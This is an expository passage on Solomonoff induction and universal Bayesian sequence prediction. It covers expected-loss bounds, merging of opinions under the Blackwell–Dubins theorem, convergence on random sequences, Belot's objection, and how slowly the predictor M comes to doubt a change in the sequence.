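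Let L(μ) be the total expected loss of someone who knows μ and always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Let L(ξ) be the total for someone who does the same with ξ's probabilities. Hutter proves that

√L(ξ) − √L(μ) ≤ √(2 K(μ) ln 2)

if every loss lies between 0 and 1. The actions must also leave the future sequence unchanged, as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. The upper limit of 1 excludes cases where a single mistake does unlimited harm.

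The proof begins with a single step. Let m be the best action according to μ and s the best according to ξ, and write r(ρ, b) for the expected loss of action b under the probabilities ρ. Since r(ξ, s) ≤ r(ξ, m),

√r(μ, s) − √r(μ, m) ≤ [√r(μ, s) − √r(ξ, s)] + [√r(ξ, m) − √r(μ, m)]

Each bracket compares the same action under two sets of probabilities. By the triangle inequality, each is at most √h, so the whole difference is at most 2√h. Hutter improves this to √(2h) by first subtracting the loss that the two actions share for each outcome. Applying the triangle inequality again, across all steps, shows that (√L(ξ) − √L(μ))² is at most twice the expected total of h. The exponential bound limits that expected total to K(μ) ln 2.

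Counting each wrong guess as a loss of 1 turns this into a bound on errors. Squaring gives

L(ξ) − L(μ) ≤ 2 K(μ) ln 2 + 2√(2 K(μ) ln 2 · L(μ))

*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives an earlier, somewhat tighter bound, under which the extra loss is at most D + √(4L(μ)D + D²), where D = K(μ) ln 2. For K(μ) = 1,000 bits, the two bounds compare as follows.

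| Errors of the informed predictor | Extra errors, square-root bound | Extra errors, earlier bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,386 | 1,386 |
| 10,000 | 8,833 | 6,004 |
| 1,000,000 | 75,852 | 53,353 |

The number of extra errors may grow without limit, but more slowly than the informed predictor's own errors. Under the square-root bound, the extra errors are at most 88% of the informed predictor's errors when it makes 10,000, and at most 7.6% when it makes a million. For sources with no randomness, the halving argument gives a better limit of 1,000 errors.

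The same 2003 paper applies its bound to a betting game. In each round, a dealer uses a computable rule to choose which of two dice to throw. One die has two black faces and four white, and the other has four black and two white. Each bet on a colour costs $3, and a correct one returns $5. On average, a player who knows the rule wins two bets in three and makes a third of a dollar per round. A player who relies on ξ has a positive expected total profit after at most 229 rounds per bit of K(μ), or 229,000 rounds if K(μ) is 1,000 bits.

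This estimate is pessimistic, because the true probabilities in this game are never close to 1/2. According to the paper, the total number of extra errors is finite if μ's probabilities stay a fixed distance from the point where the best guess changes. Here ξ's probability must be off by at least 1/6 for the player to choose the wrong colour, which means a divergence of at least 1/18. The expected number of wrong choices is therefore at most 18 K(μ) ln 2, or about 12,500 for a 1,000-bit source. Each wrong choice costs $1.67 on average, so the player is ahead after at most 62,400 rounds.

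### Where the bounds are tight

The limit on total divergence is exact in some cases. After a string x, μ has a posterior weight of w(μ)μ(x)/ξ(x), so

ln [μ(x)/ξ(x)] = K(μ) ln 2 + ln(posterior weight of μ)

If the data eventually rule out every alternative, the posterior weight of μ tends to 1 and the total expected divergence equals K(μ) ln 2. If some alternatives keep a share of the weight, the total is smaller. They can keep a share only if they predict almost as well as μ, so ξ has less error to correct.

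For deterministic sources, the bound on the number of errors is also tight. One example is a class of 2^n equally weighted binary sequences, one beginning with each possible string of length n. For any deterministic predictor, one of these sequences contradicts all of its first n guesses, so the predictor makes at least n errors on that sequence. ξ makes at most n errors on any sequence in the class.

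The noisy case is less clear-cut. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* considers a class of sources that toss a slightly biased coin at every step, with a bias whose direction may change from step to step. Suppose there are 10,000 steps, the favoured symbol always has probability 0.55, and the class contains one source for each possible pattern of favoured symbols, all with equal weight. A predictor that is given the pattern makes 4,500 errors in expectation. Past symbols give no information about later ones, so any other predictor makes 5,000 expected errors on average over the class, and at least 500 extra on some source. The mixture gives both symbols probability 1/2 at every step. If it breaks these ties by always guessing 0, it makes 1,000 extra errors in expectation on the source that always favours 1.

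The total squared error here, counting both symbols, is 50. Using 50 in place of D in the earlier bound gives exactly 1,000 extra errors, so the conversion from squared error to wrong guesses can't be improved in general. But each source has a weight of 2^(−10,000), and setting D from that weight gives a useless limit of about 20,000 extra errors, more than the 10,000 steps. The paper also describes a class of just two sources on which the extra errors come within a factor of about ln n of the square-root rate set by the weight.

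The square-root term is unnecessary for some loss functions. Under log loss, the regret bound limits the total extra loss to K(μ) bits. The same paper states that the total extra loss is also finite for squared error when the predictor can report any probability.

The paper also proves that predicting with ξ is Pareto optimal for every choice of positive weights. This means that no predictor can have an expected loss at least as low as ξ's on every source in the class and strictly lower on some source. Such a predictor would have a lower average loss over the class, weighted as in ξ, but acting on ξ's probabilities already minimises that average. A Pareto optimal predictor can still perform poorly on any particular source.

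### What the total averages over

The theorem limits the total expected error over all time but largely leaves open when the errors occur. The 34,700 large deviations in the earlier example could come at the start or in bursts separated by long periods of accurate prediction.

The expectation also averages over histories, weighting each by its probability under μ. This seems to allow very large errors after rare histories. For a source of 1,000 bits, the squared errors after a one-in-a-million history could add up to about 347 million without violating the bound.

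Applying the theorem again after the rare history gives a much better limit. As Lattimore and colleagues use in their proof, ξ's predictions after x are those of a new mixture in which μ's starting weight is its posterior weight. The expected divergence still to come is therefore at most

K(μ) ln 2 + ln [ξ(x)/μ(x)]

Since ξ(x) is at most 1, the second term is at most ln(1/μ(x)). For a history with a probability of one in a million, this adds at most 13.8 to the original 693, and the expected total of the remaining squared errors is at most about 353. As μ(x) approaches 0, the bound can grow without limit. If μ(x) is exactly 0, the theorem does not restrict what ξ predicts after x.

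## Merging of opinions: convergence about the whole future

The bound on total error concerns predictions of the next symbol, but a belief such as "all ravens are black" concerns every future observation. A predictor can be almost certain that the next raven will be black and still give the general claim a probability of 0. Dominance rules this out. If the source is computable, M's probabilities converge to the true ones for every event, including events that depend on the whole infinite sequence.

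### Three kinds of merging

An event is a set of infinite sequences, such as those that continue with two 1s or those that contain infinitely many 0s. After a history x, the *total variation distance* between a predictor ρ and a source μ is the largest gap between their probabilities for any event A:

sup |ρ(A|x) − μ(A|x)|

In the earlier example, ρ is a fair coin and μ is a source that emits 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 and then behaves like a fair coin. Before the first 0, their probabilities differ most for the event that the next two symbols are both 1s. This event has probability 4/9 under μ and 1/4 under ρ, so the distance is 7/36, or about 0.19. Once a 0 has appeared, the distance is 0.

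Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) collects three definitions from the literature. In each, μ generates the history and convergence must occur with μ-probability 1.

- *Strong merging*: the total variation distance tends to 0.
- *Weak merging*: the distance tends to 0 when A ranges only over events about the next d symbols, for every fixed d.
- *Almost weak merging*: the average of this restricted distance over the first n steps tends to 0. The predictor may be badly wrong at infinitely many steps, as long as they become rare enough.

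Strong merging implies weak merging, which implies almost weak merging. Laplace's rule shows that weak merging does not imply strong merging. For a coin with any bias r, the rule's probability for a 1 tends to r, and after a long history the next d symbols can hardly change its estimate, so it merges weakly with the coin. But the rule always assigns probability 0 to the event that the long-run frequency of 1s is exactly r, which has probability 1 under the coin, so the total variation distance is always 1.

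To separate the other two, suppose the source emits only 1s and the predictor is certain of a 1 at every step except steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it gives 1 a probability of 1/2. The first million steps include 20 of these exceptions, so the average error in predicting the next symbol is 0.00001, and this average tends to 0. But the error returns to 1/2 at every exception, however late, so the predictor does not merge weakly.

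A predictor can also guess as well as someone who knows the true probabilities, even if it doesn't merge in any of these senses. If a coin lands on 1 with probability 1/3 and the predictor always assigns that outcome probability 1/4, both will guess 0 at every step and make the same number of errors, but the predictor's probability for 1 will stay 1/12 too low.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that ρ merges strongly with μ if μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ, meaning that every event with ρ-probability 0 also has μ-probability 0.

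The proof compares the two measures through a density. Absolute continuity guarantees a nonnegative function f on infinite sequences such that μ(A) is the integral of f over A, weighted by ρ. Write f_t for the ratio μ(x)/ρ(x), where x is the first t symbols. This ratio is the average of f over the continuations of x, again weighted by ρ. After x, the density of μ relative to ρ is f/f_t, so the total variation distance equals

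½ E_ρ( |f − f_t| given x ) / f_t

It remains to show that this tends to 0. The main tool is Lévy's Upward Theorem, which Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, call a cornerstone of Bayesian epistemology. The theorem states that the expected value of a quantity, given longer and longer histories, converges with probability 1 to the quantity's actual value. So f_t tends to f. For any rational number c,

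|f − f_t| ≤ |f − c| + |c − f_t|

By Lévy's theorem, the expected value of |f − c| given x tends to |f − c|. The second term also tends to |f − c|. In the limit, the expected value of |f − f_t| is therefore at most 2|f − c|, and since we can choose c as close to f as we like, the limit is 0. Dividing by f_t leaves the limit at 0, because f is positive with μ-probability 1.

The theorem requires that every event with ξ-probability 0 also have μ-probability 0. This holds because dominance extends from finite strings to every event A, so ξ(A) ≥ w(μ)μ(A).

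The theorem doesn't apply directly to M, because M is a semimeasure and the theorem is about probability measures. One remedy is to add a third symbol as an end marker, and to treat the output of any program that stops printing as continuing with end markers forever. M is then an ordinary measure on sequences of three symbols, and it still dominates μ, which gives end markers probability 0. So M merges strongly with every computable measure. In particular, the probability M assigns to the sequence ever stopping tends to 0.

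Solomonoff's normalisation is another remedy that works, as is a construction that Leike credits to Gács, which counts only the programs whose output never ends. Both resulting priors dominate μ, so they merge with μ and therefore with each other, although they may differ considerably at any given time. These results do not cover sources that are themselves semimeasures. Sterkenburg observes that it is unclear what convergence would mean for such sources, since they may stop and leave no infinite sequence to converge on.

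Absolute continuity is also close to necessary. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a converse in 1994. As stated by Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni in *Merging and Testing Opinions* (2014), if ρ gives every finite string positive probability and merges strongly with μ, then μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ. To see why, suppose some event A had ρ-probability 0 but positive μ-probability. No history could raise ρ's probability for A above 0. But on the sequences in A, μ's probability for A would tend to 1 by Lévy's theorem, so the distance would also tend to 1.

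The condition about finite strings matters. Leike describes a predictor that does not meet it but still merges strongly with every source in its class. At each step, the predictor selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of hypothesis and data, and predicts with that hypothesis alone. The selected hypothesis may assign probability zero to the symbol that comes next, in which case the predictor selects another hypothesis.

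### All ravens are black

Leike applies strong merging to an example from Rathmanner and Hutter. Each observation is one of four symbols: a black raven, a non-black raven, a black object that is not a raven, or a non-black object that is not a raven. The hypothesis H is the set of infinite sequences in which no non-black raven ever appears. If μ is computable and gives H probability 1, then with μ-probability 1, M(H|x) tends to 1 as the observed sequence x grows, even though x is always finite and H concerns infinitely many observations.

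Laplace's rule never gets there. With four symbols, it gives each symbol a probability of one more than its count, divided by n + 4. After n observations without a non-black raven, its probability that the next m will not contain one either is

(n + 3)/(n + m + 3)

After a million black ravens, Laplace's rule gives about even odds that a non-black raven will turn up within the next million. The probability that the next m ravens are all black falls to 0 as m grows, so the rule always gives probability 0 to H, the hypothesis that all ravens are black.

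H must start with some positive probability. Suppose a predictor gives a weight of 1/1,000 to H, "no non-black raven will ever appear", and the remaining weight to Laplace's rule, and tracks only whether a non-black raven has appeared. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 3/(n + 3) to seeing none in n observations. After a million observations without one, the odds in favour of H are about 334 to 1.

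Strong merging also covers false hypotheses. For any event A, Lévy's theorem implies that μ(A|x) tends to 1 if the sequence belongs to A and to 0 if it doesn't. Since M merges with μ, M(A|x) does the same, with μ-probability 1.

But M's confidence need not rise with every black raven. The philosopher Jean Nicod proposed that seeing an F that is a G always supports "all Fs are Gs". Leike repeats a counterexample by the statistician I. J. Good, which compares two worlds. One has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so drawing one is evidence that a white raven exists. According to Leike, M also violates Nicod's criterion. On a computable sequence with no randomness, observing a black raven would lower M's probability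 for H at infinitely many steps, though the normalised prior has only finitely many such steps. If H is true, both still converge to certainty about it, so any drops must become small.

### A coin with an incomputable bias

Let μ be a coin that lands on 1 with incomputable probability r. Leike shows that M does not merge strongly with this coin. By the converse theorem, proving this only requires finding an event with μ-probability 1 and M-probability 0.

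Leike uses the event that the long-run frequency of 1s equals r, which works for all but countably many values of r. The exceptions include incomputable numbers that some algorithm approaches in the limit. For such an r, a program can print a sequence whose frequency of 1s follows the algorithm's successive estimates and so tends to r. M therefore gives the event a positive probability.

For every incomputable r, a narrower event has probability 1 under the coin and probability 0 under M. The event is that, for some constant c, the frequency after n tosses is always within c/n^(1/4) of r. If M gave this event a positive probability, some program running on random bits would have a positive chance of printing such a sequence. One could then fix c and the first few random bits so that more than half of the remaining inputs led to sequences that satisfy the condition with that c. A majority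 vote among the remaining inputs would give r to any desired accuracy, so r would be computable.

No other prior could merge strongly with every coin either, a result that Leike credits to Daniil Ryabko. The events "the long-run frequency is r" are mutually exclusive for different values of r, so a probability measure can give positive probability to at most countably many of them. But there are uncountably many possible biases.

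Still, M predicts the tosses well, because its total squared error grows at most logarithmically. Suppose the shortest program for Laplace's rule has 100 bits. Then the expected total squared error of ξ over a million tosses is at most about 41.6. Its probability for a 1 is therefore off by more than 0.1 at no more than 4,160 of those steps, on average. Over a billion tosses, this bound rises only to about 4,500. The fraction of steps with a large error tends to 0.

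Leike reaches the same conclusion another way. Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky proved that weak dominance implies almost weak merging, and M weakly dominates the coin. Neither argument rules out large errors at infinitely many steps.

Leike also proves almost weak merging for the speed prior, a computable variant of M that gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. The speed prior merges in this sense with every measure that an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time.

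### Which sequences "probability 1" includes

Strong merging can fail on a set of sequences with μ-probability 0, and for some choices of M this set includes sequences that look typical of μ. *Martin-Löf randomness* makes "look typical" precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random under μ if M(x)/μ(x) stays below some constant for all its prefixes x. This means that the wealth of a gambler who bets according to M at odds that are fair under μ stays bounded. The set of Martin-Löf random sequences has μ-probability 1.

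Hutter and Muchnik construct their exceptional sequence, α, from M. The nth symbol is 0 if M assigns the resulting string a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. The two possible strings together have a probability of at most 2^(−n+1), so if the one ending in 0 has more than 2^(−n), the one ending in 1 has less. M therefore never assigns the first n symbols of α more than 2^(−n), their probability under a fair coin, so α is random under a fair coin.

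As the approximations to M rise, the approximations to α only move later in dictionary order. An algorithm can therefore approximate from below a semimeasure ν that assigns fair-coin probability to the sequences before α. Wherever α has a 0, any sequence that matches α up to that point and then has a 1 comes after α, so ν gives the 0 a probability of 1 given the earlier bits.

Finally, a mixture with weight 8/9 on ν and 1/9 on M still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is a universal prior. But wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, which happens at about a quarter of all steps, this prior gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, when the correct value is 1/2. So even the average error on α does not tend to 0.

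Leike reports that Lattimore and Hutter later showed that convergence on all Martin-Löf random sequences fails for M in general.

Some predictors other than M converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik build one, W, by averaging only over semimeasures that are close to being measures. W is lower semicomputable but does not dominate the whole class. Their proof uses a mixture of all computable measures, whose total Hellinger distance from μ is finite along each random sequence. Their bound grows doubly exponentially with the complexity of μ, which makes it far larger than the bound on M's expected error. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) instead predicts with the single computable measure that best explains the data so far. The total squared error is then finite both in expectation and along every Martin-Löf random sequence.

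In *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) characterise Martin-Löf randomness in terms of computable predictors. Let μ be a computable measure that gives every finite string positive probability, and consider all computable predictors that do the same and whose expected total KL divergence from μ is finite. A sequence is Martin-Löf random under μ exactly when every such predictor has a finite total divergence along it. If the expected total must also be computable, the theorem instead characterises Schnorr randomness, a weaker notion that uses fewer tests.

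So on any sequence that passes all the tests, all these predictors come to agree with μ about the next symbol. M's expected total divergence is also finite, but the theorem doesn't apply to M because M is not computable, so the theorem is consistent with the failure on α. Huttegger and colleagues note that nobody has yet described in terms of randomness exactly which sequences M converges on.

### Predictable symbols in an unpredictable sequence

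All these results assume that a computable measure generates the whole sequence. This is a serious restriction for image classification, where a simple rule may determine the labels from the images, but the images themselves may not come from any computable distribution. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) ask in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* whether the predictor still learns the labels. Their simplest case is a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary.

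Let f be a computable rule that, after any string, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, then the probability that the normalised prior assigns to the correct bit tends to 1 over the steps where f makes a prediction.

The proof compares the probabilities of the wrong and right continuations. If a program's output violates the rule, an algorithm can cut it off just after the first violation, because f is computable. The modified program has only one possible final output, like a program that prints a string and halts. The total probability of programs leading to a wrong continuation y is therefore at most a constant times 2^(−K(y)). Changing the last bit of y gives the right continuation x, which has the same complexity up to a constant. By a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, 2^(−K(x))/M(x) tends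 to 0 along every infinite sequence, so the wrong continuation's share of the probability also tends to 0.

Without normalisation, M can fail to converge even on the repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues construct sequences on which, at infinitely many steps, M puts nearly all its probability on the output stopping. If every bit of such a sequence is written twice, M's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. The missing probability goes to the output stopping rather than to the wrong bit, and M's probability for the right bit stays above a positive constant. Always guessing the more probable bit therefore eventually leads to no mistakes on the repeated bits. This is a rare case in which normalisation affects whether the predictor converges.

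The rule f does not have to give an answer after every string, as long as it does so along the actual sequence. For example, let the sequence consist of programs that halt, each followed by the first bit of its output. The normalised prior learns to predict these output bits, however the programs were chosen. The paper left open how fast the predictions converge, whether they still converge when the rule is only probabilistic (so that some labels are wrong at random), and whether f may run forever at the steps where it abstains.

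### The believer's own measure

For a Bayesian who does not know μ, "probability 1" usually means probability 1 under their own prior. Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this makes the convergence theorems a liability. Someone who is certain that a coin has a bias of 1/3 is also certain of converging to the truth, but will fail if the coin has any other bias. Every prior gives probability 0 to the set of sequences on which it fails, however large that set is.

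Belot's main case is whether a binary sequence is eventually constant, which no finite history settles. A prior is open-minded if, after any finite history, some finite continuations would bring its probability for "eventually constant" to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2. Alternating between the two kinds of continuation produces a sequence on which this probability switches between the two ranges infinitely often.

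According to Belot, such sequences are typical in the topological sense. Suppose two players take turns extending a string by as many symbols as they like. A set of infinite sequences is *residual*, or topologically large, if the second player can always force the resulting sequence into it. Here the second player can push the prior's probability above 1/2 and back below it on every turn, so the sequences on which the prior never settles form a residual set. An open-minded Bayesian must be certain of success even though failure is typical in this sense.

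M is open-minded in this sense because, after any history, a long enough run of 0s brings its probability for "eventually constant" close to 1, and typical coin tosses bring it close to 0. Belot's conclusion therefore applies to M. But the sequences on which M never settles have probability 0 under every computable source as well as under M itself, so no algorithm, even one with access to random bits, has a positive chance of producing one. The charge of arrogance against M therefore amounts to an objection to being certain that the source is computable.

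Topological size may also be a poor guide to what to expect. In the same game, the second player can bring the frequency of 1s above 0.9 and then below 0.1 on every turn. The sequences whose frequency never settles are therefore residual, so by Belot's standard a fair coin would typically violate the law of large numbers.

Some replies keep Belot's standard but change the theory of probability. In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga (2016) points out that Belot's argument needs countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Bayesians who reject this rule may give their own failure a positive probability. Nielsen and Stewart defend and extend this reply. They also argue that Belot's argument needs only the premise that such modesty is rationally permissible, not that it is mandatory.

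This reply has serious drawbacks. Gong and colleagues argue in *Deceptive Credences* that the modest probabilities proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Pomatto and colleagues show that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem can fail without countable additivity, so that two Bayesians with compatible initial opinions disagree forever. Anyone who relies on M's strong merging therefore has good reason to keep countable additivity.

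*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) keeps countable additivity and argues that the worry largely disappears for a large but finite number of observations. A Bayesian who is certain of eventually learning whether all ravens are black can still give a substantial probability to being wrong after a million observations, or any other fixed number. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not specify how many observations would be enough.

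## When the errors occur

The bound on total expected error does not determine how many observations are enough. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, use a source that emits, for example, l ones and then zeros forever. After a long run of 1s, M assigns a probability close to 1 to another 1, so it makes a large error at the first 0. Specifying this source takes about as many bits as specifying l, and some enormous numbers have very short programs. If l = 2^1000, the total bound is small, but the large error comes at step 2^1000 + 1, however harmful a mistake at that step would be.

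Knowing K(μ) also doesn't let anyone calculate a step after which M is sure to predict well. Only finitely many deterministic sources have a complexity of at most k bits, so M predicts all of them well from some step onwards. But that step must come after every switch whose date can be specified in up to about k bits. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) compares several versions of "the largest number that k bits can describe", all of which grow faster than any computable function of k.

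### Independent draws

For narrower classes of sources, useful guarantees do exist for each step. After n tosses of a fair coin, the expected squared error of Laplace's rule is

(n/4) / (n + 2)²

which is slightly less than 1/(4n). After 10,000 tosses, its prediction is typically off by about 0.005. Hutter gives a similar bound for a mixture over coins of every computable bias θ, with weights 2^(−K(θ)). At step n, the expected squared Hellinger distance is at most a constant times K(θ)/n.

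The sum of these bounds over the first n steps grows like the logarithm of n, so they limit the sum of the errors less tightly than the total bound does, but they apply at every n. They hold because each toss has the same probabilities as the last, whereas M has to allow for sources that change their behaviour at some distant date.

### The sequence 1, 1, 1, …

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He believed the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the probability that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. After n ones, the rule assigns probability 1/(n + 2) to the next bit being 0. A predictor that starts with half its weight on "always 1" and half on Laplace's rule does much better, assigning that 0 a probability of 1/(n + 2)².

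M behaves differently. Up to a constant factor,

M(0|1ⁿ) = 2^(−K(n))

where 1ⁿ stands for n ones. The constant depends on the reference machine.

The probability is at least this large because we can extend the shortest program for n with instructions to print n ones and then a 0. This program has K(n) + c bits, where c doesn't depend on n. So M(1ⁿ0) is at least 2^(−K(n)−c), and dividing by M(1ⁿ), which is at most 1, can't make it smaller.

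The proof of the other direction uses the fact that a sequence can have its first 0 in only one place. The values M(1ⁿ0) therefore sum to at most 1 over all n, and an algorithm can approximate them from below. Any weights on the whole numbers with these two properties are at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)), because one can turn them into a code. M(1ⁿ) never falls below the probability of the short program that prints 1s forever, so dividing by M(1ⁿ) adds only another constant factor.

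The total of these errors is finite for the same reason: at most one of the events "the first 0 comes after exactly n ones" can occur. The error is therefore below 1/n for most n. If it were above 1/n for half of the numbers n between N/2 and N, each of those errors would add more than 1/N to the total, and together they would add at least 1/4. Since the total is finite, this can happen for only finitely many of the ranges 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. The same argument works with any other fixed fraction in place of half.

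The exceptions are numbers with short descriptions. Most numbers near 2^1000 have a complexity of at least about 1,000 bits, but describing 2^1000 itself takes little more than describing its exponent, 1,000. A simple code describes any number j in about 2 log₂ j bits, so the exponent takes about 20 bits. Ignoring constant factors, the three predictors compare as follows.

| Predictor | Probability of a 0 after 2^1000 ones | After a typical nearby number of ones |
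|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 2^(−1000) | 2^(−1000) |
| Half weight on "always 1" | 2^(−2000) | 2^(−2000) |
| M | At least 2^(−20) | At most 2^(−1000) |

Hutter calls such dates "magic" and gives 2^20 as an example. The spikes at powers of two don't make the total infinite, because the spike at 2^j is about 2^(−K(j)) high, and the sum of these heights is also finite.

Hutter partly defends this behaviour. People did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. We also rarely know exactly when a sequence began. Nobody knows how many times the sun has risen, for example, and averaging over the possible starting dates would flatten the spikes.

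The lower bound holds for any history, not only runs of 1s. After n − 1 symbols, M gives every possible next symbol a probability of at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Hutter proves this by taking each program that prints the history and adding a short prefix that makes it print the chosen symbol at step n. On a computable sequence, the wrong symbol's probability is also at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)). This constant depends on the sequence and can grow as fast as 2^(2k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence.

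### No computable rate

Even for the sequence of 1s, no computable function that is always positive and tends to 0 bounds M's error from some point on. This rules out slow guarantees too, such as an error that eventually stays below 1/log₂ n. To prove it, let f be any such function, and for each k, let n be the first number at which f(n) falls below 2^(−k). Anyone who knows k can find this n by computing f(1), f(2) and so on, so K(n) is at most about 2 log₂ k plus a constant. M's error after n ones is therefore at least a constant times 1/k², while f(n) is less than 2^(−k). Taking larger and larger k gives infinitely many n at which the error is far above f(n).

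If f(n) = 1/log₂ n and k = 30, the first n at which f falls below 2^(−30) is 2^(2^30) + 1. Even if the constant were only 1/1,000, M's error at that n would be more than 1,000 times f(n).

This follows from dominance. A source that emits n ones and then a 0 has a complexity of about K(n), so any predictor that dominates all computable sources must give the 0 a probability of at least about 2^(−K(n)). The mixture of "always 1" and Laplace's rule has a computable convergence rate because it gives such sources much less weight. If the 1s stopped after 2^1000 steps, this mixture would lose about 2,000 bits on the next symbol, while M would lose about 20 bits plus a constant.

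### Doubt about the next symbol and about the whole future

The probability that a 0 will ever appear is larger than the probability that it will come next. After n ones it is, up to a constant factor, the sum of 2^(−K(k)) over all k from n onwards. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, bound this kind of doubt from below using only the largest term. Let m(n) be the smallest value of K(k) over all k ≥ n. Then the doubt that the 1s will continue forever is at least a constant times

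2^(−m(n))

This bound does not dip at complicated values of n, because there is always a larger number that is simple. After a typical number of ones just above 2^1000, M gives a 0 at the next step a probability below about 2^(−1000). But the probability it gives to a 0 appearing at any later step is still at least about 2^(−20), because the sequence could switch at the simple number 2^1001.

The doubt falls more slowly than any computable rate, now at every large n. Let f be computable, positive and never increasing, with limit 0. Suppose f(n) lies between 2^(−k−1) and 2^(−k). The first number at which f falls below 2^(−k−1) comes after n, and its complexity is at most about 2 log₂ k plus a constant. So 2^(−m(n)) is at least a constant times 1/k², which exceeds f(n) once n, and therefore k, is large enough.

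The lower bound on the error for the next symbol is 2^(−K(n)). It is guaranteed to exceed any given computable rate at infinitely many steps, but not at every step from some point on. The bound 2^(−m(n)) can't apply to the next symbol at every step, because it eventually stays above 1/n, which is a computable rate. Errors of that size would add up to infinity, which the total bound rules out.

Busy beaver numbers measure how long M's doubt about the whole future lasts. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) shows that the largest number with complexity at most m is, up to a constant shift in m, the longest running time of any halting program of at most m bits. So the doubt can't fall below about 2^(−m) until n exceeds that running time.

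The sum can also exceed its largest term by more than a constant factor. Andreev's results show that if every remaining term is below 2^(−k), the remaining sum is at most a constant times 2^(K(k)−k), and for infinitely many k it is at least about k · 2^(−k). *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) shows that the remaining sum shrinks at least as slowly, up to a constant factor, as that of any convergent computable series.

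Without normalisation, the next-symbol error also includes the chance that the output stops. Leike and Hutter describe a program with a number n built in that continues printing the sequence past step n. Before printing each later symbol t, the program searches for a description of t shorter than log₂ t bits. If t has none, the search never ends and the output stops. For large n, this happens at some step between n and 4n.

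For n = 2^1000, M therefore assigns a probability of at least about 2^(−20) to the output stopping at some step t whose complexity K(t) is at least 1,000 bits. At that step, M's probability for the correct symbol is below 1 by far more than 2^(−K(t)), even though its probability for the wrong symbol is tiny.

### When only some symbols follow a rule

For the sequence of 1s, the next-symbol errors have a finite sum, so the probability M assigns to the 1s continuing forever approaches 1. This can fail when a rule fixes only some of the symbols. Suppose every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Lattimore and colleagues showed that the normalised prior learns to predict the even-numbered bits, but their proof relied on an unpublished theorem and gave no rate. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives both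 a proof and a rate for rules that an algorithm can always check.

They prove that the errors on the fixed bits have a finite sum when squared or raised to any other power above 1. But for some choices of the odd-numbered bits, the errors themselves add up to infinity, though slowly, with a total over N symbols at most of the order of (log N)² (log log N)². Because the total is infinite, the probabilities M assigns to the successive even-numbered 0s, each calculated after the preceding odd-numbered bit arrives, have a product of 0. By this measure, a 1 is certain to appear eventually in an even position, even though M assigns a probability close to 1 to the next 0 at each late step.

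Bauwens and Kuznetsov explain the difficulty with a game. Alice puts weights totaling at most 1 on strings, to represent programs that break the rule at those strings. Bob distributes one unit of probability over the sequences, and neither player can take anything back. Bob wants the ratios of weight to probability to sum to at most 1 along every sequence. He could achieve this if he knew Alice's weights in advance.

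But suppose Alice starts with 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00. Bob must send at least 1/2 of his probability through 0. If he sends more, less than 1/2 is left for the string 1, and Alice wins by putting 1/2 there. If he sends exactly 1/2, all of it must go on to 00. Alice then puts 1/2 on 01. Bob can send at most his other 1/2 there, so the ratios on 0 and 01 add up to at least 5/4.

The odd-numbered bits that cause this problem have probability 0 under every computable measure. A predictor that treats those bits as inputs instead of predicting them also avoids the problem, because its errors have a finite sum.

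The squared-error bound for a general rule of k bits grows exponentially with k. For classifiers that run within a fixed computable time limit, Bauwens and Kuznetsov reduce the bound to roughly k³, apart from logarithmic factors. Their example is learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones, where the classifier may be far simpler than any realistic distribution over films.

### What the data so far add

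The total bound treats all sources of the same complexity alike, even after the data have revealed most of what there is to know about the source. Chernov and colleagues prove a bound that takes the data into account. Let x be the first l symbols, and let K(μ|x) be the length of the shortest program that specifies μ when it can also read x. After x, the expected total divergence still to come is at most

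[K(μ|x) + K(l)] ln 2

plus a constant. The proof constructs a predictor that agrees with M on the first l symbols and then switches to a mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν|x)). Specifying this predictor takes about K(l) bits, so M dominates it with a factor of about 2^(−K(l)).

Their example is a sequence in which every symbol is the same picture, 512 × 512 pixels in 24-bit colour. If the picture has no regularities, its complexity is 6,291,456 bits, and the total bound allows a divergence of about 4.4 million. After the first picture, K(μ|x) is only a constant, so the new bound limits all remaining divergence to a constant.

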